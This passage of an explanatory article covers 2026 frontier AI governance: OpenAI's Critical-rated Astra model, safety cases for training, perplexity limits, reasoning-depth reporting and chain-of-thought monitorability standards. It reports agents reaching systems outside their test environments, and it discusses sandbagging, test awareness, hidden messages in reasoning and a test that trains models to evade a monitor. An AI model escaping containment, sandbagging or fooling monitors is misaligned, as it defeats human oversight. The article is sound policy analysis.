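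This reverses the burden of proof, which seems right when the tests are so likely to underestimate a model. It didn't delay Astra for long. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI thus came close to saying that Astra could carry out a dangerous autonomous plan if it had a harmful goal. It had stopped arguing that the model was incapable and was relying instead on Astra's training to behave well, safeguards against misuse, and monitoring.

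Anthropic has made its response less automatic. Under its earlier policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic would respond to the risk of misaligned goals with an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks and explained how it had made them acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and is, according to Anthropic's page on the policy, a comprehensive rewrite built on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

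That may be realistic, since a pause by one company does less good if a less careful competitor takes the lead. But it makes the response to a dangerous model depend partly on how fast other companies are moving, which is not evidence about the model's safety.

On 28 September, after agents had again reached systems outside their test environments, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for training. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already included the idea of making safety cases for development as well as release, but OpenAI still called them an "aspirational north star".

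The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop if the rate got too high. They would also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to write reasoning that merely looks good. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would also answer for safety in their performance reviews.

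OpenAI's guidelines covered only training, not use of the finished model, and the managers with a veto would all work for the company. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research later found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

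By 18 November, OpenAI had gone further. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their own environments. That last test depends on the models trying their best, so it too would be vulnerable to sandbagging.

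### Setting a limit before the tests fail

In his November essay, Pachocki instead proposes that companies agree on a limit that doesn't depend on choosing the right harmful tasks, since testers may not know what to look for in the next model. The limit would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Companies would promise not to pass it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

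OpenAI measures perplexity on its internal code. The logarithm of perplexity is the pre-training loss, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that produced the mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. These differences are so small that nobody could have predicted the abilities from the loss alone.

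Perplexity is a poor guide to planning, however, because it doesn't reflect the training that most directly teaches a model to finish long tasks. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on the index that Kaplan used, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit on pre-training by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat.

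Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than other ways of slowing down. One of their objections is that a company could get round the limit, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so was worse at predicting ordinary text.

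Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, outside auditors working within the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. On 30 November, OpenAI also said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it wanted to use perplexity alongside other tests. It said the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people or software can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It gave no figure for the limit and no way to enforce it.

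### Reporting depth before training

If the condition is monitorability, companies could give a warning before they start training a model, because they could already calculate its opaque serial depth from its design, the training method and the way they intend to run it.

Redwood Research wants companies to report depth regularly for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would include prototypes that nobody outside the company can use, because a company loses less by dropping a design early than after years of investment. An outside body would check the figures. It might not need to see the designs, since it could interview employees and give them a confidential way to report false statements.

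Companies could report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues' method gives a depth of at most 1,954 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The figure would be 2.6 times that for the ordinary 60-layer model described earlier, about 11 times for the same model with four loops, and about 2,600 times for a version that took 1,000 hidden reasoning steps. Outsiders could check the figure for Gemma, but they can't check Pachocki's comparison of OpenAI's models with GPT-4.

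Reports like these would catch a move to loops, hidden reasoning steps or unreadable memory. They would miss several other ways to lose readable reasoning:

- Reinforcement learning can make the written reasoning hard to follow without changing the depth at all.
- Agents that share parts of their internal memory could exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth.
- A shallow model trained on the outputs of a deep one might inherit skills it couldn't have learned by itself. Sheffield and colleagues are especially concerned about the ability to hide messages in its reasoning.

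Redwood Research also points out that if very deep models already exchange messages in ordinary language, switching them to internal numbers would barely change the measured depth, but people could no longer read the messages.

For these reasons, Redwood Research wants companies to publish tests of monitorability too. In one suggested test, a model does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a second, harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it by reading its reasoning. Testers would first simply tell the model not to get caught, then write better prompts, and finally train it to evade the monitor. Testers could also compare how much a new design improves a model's results with and without written reasoning. If the results without written reasoning improve unusually fast, the model has probably become better at hidden reasoning, whatever its depth.

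Depth and monitorability tests make up for each other's weaknesses. Depth can't show what a model has learned, and a model that recognises a monitorability test could behave differently in it. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that tests alone will overestimate safety, so any agreement should also cover architecture. ("Neuralese" means reasoning in a network's internal numbers.)

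### Calls for a common standard

Researchers from competing companies have agreed on the general aim for some time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Its co-signatories, about forty in all, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, published its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommended standard tests, with the results published alongside each model.

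Companies have some of the tools they would need. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 tests in 24 environments and reports that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But companies publish results unevenly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four measures: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model did, how often monitors catch bad behaviour, and how much it helps monitors to read the reasoning. An audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

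A company that keeps its reasoning readable may end up with slower or more expensive models, so it has a reason to wait for other companies to do it first. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* lists three ways to deal with this from *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo. If the disadvantage is small, the companies could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable. A government could require readable reasoning, or buy only from companies that provide it. If a government feared that development would move abroad, it could seek an international agreement.

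No law or binding commitment appears to limit the architecture a developer may choose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture and number of parameters, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Regulators could learn of a change this way, but the requirement doesn't prevent a change or make it public. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't prescribe a design.

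OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company applies the California act and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI says its processes cover released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get round human oversight. A prototype with deep hidden reasoning might therefore fall outside these processes until its release. Under the current rules, a company could adopt such a design without permission, and the public might first hear of it from the press, as happened with the reports about Astra.
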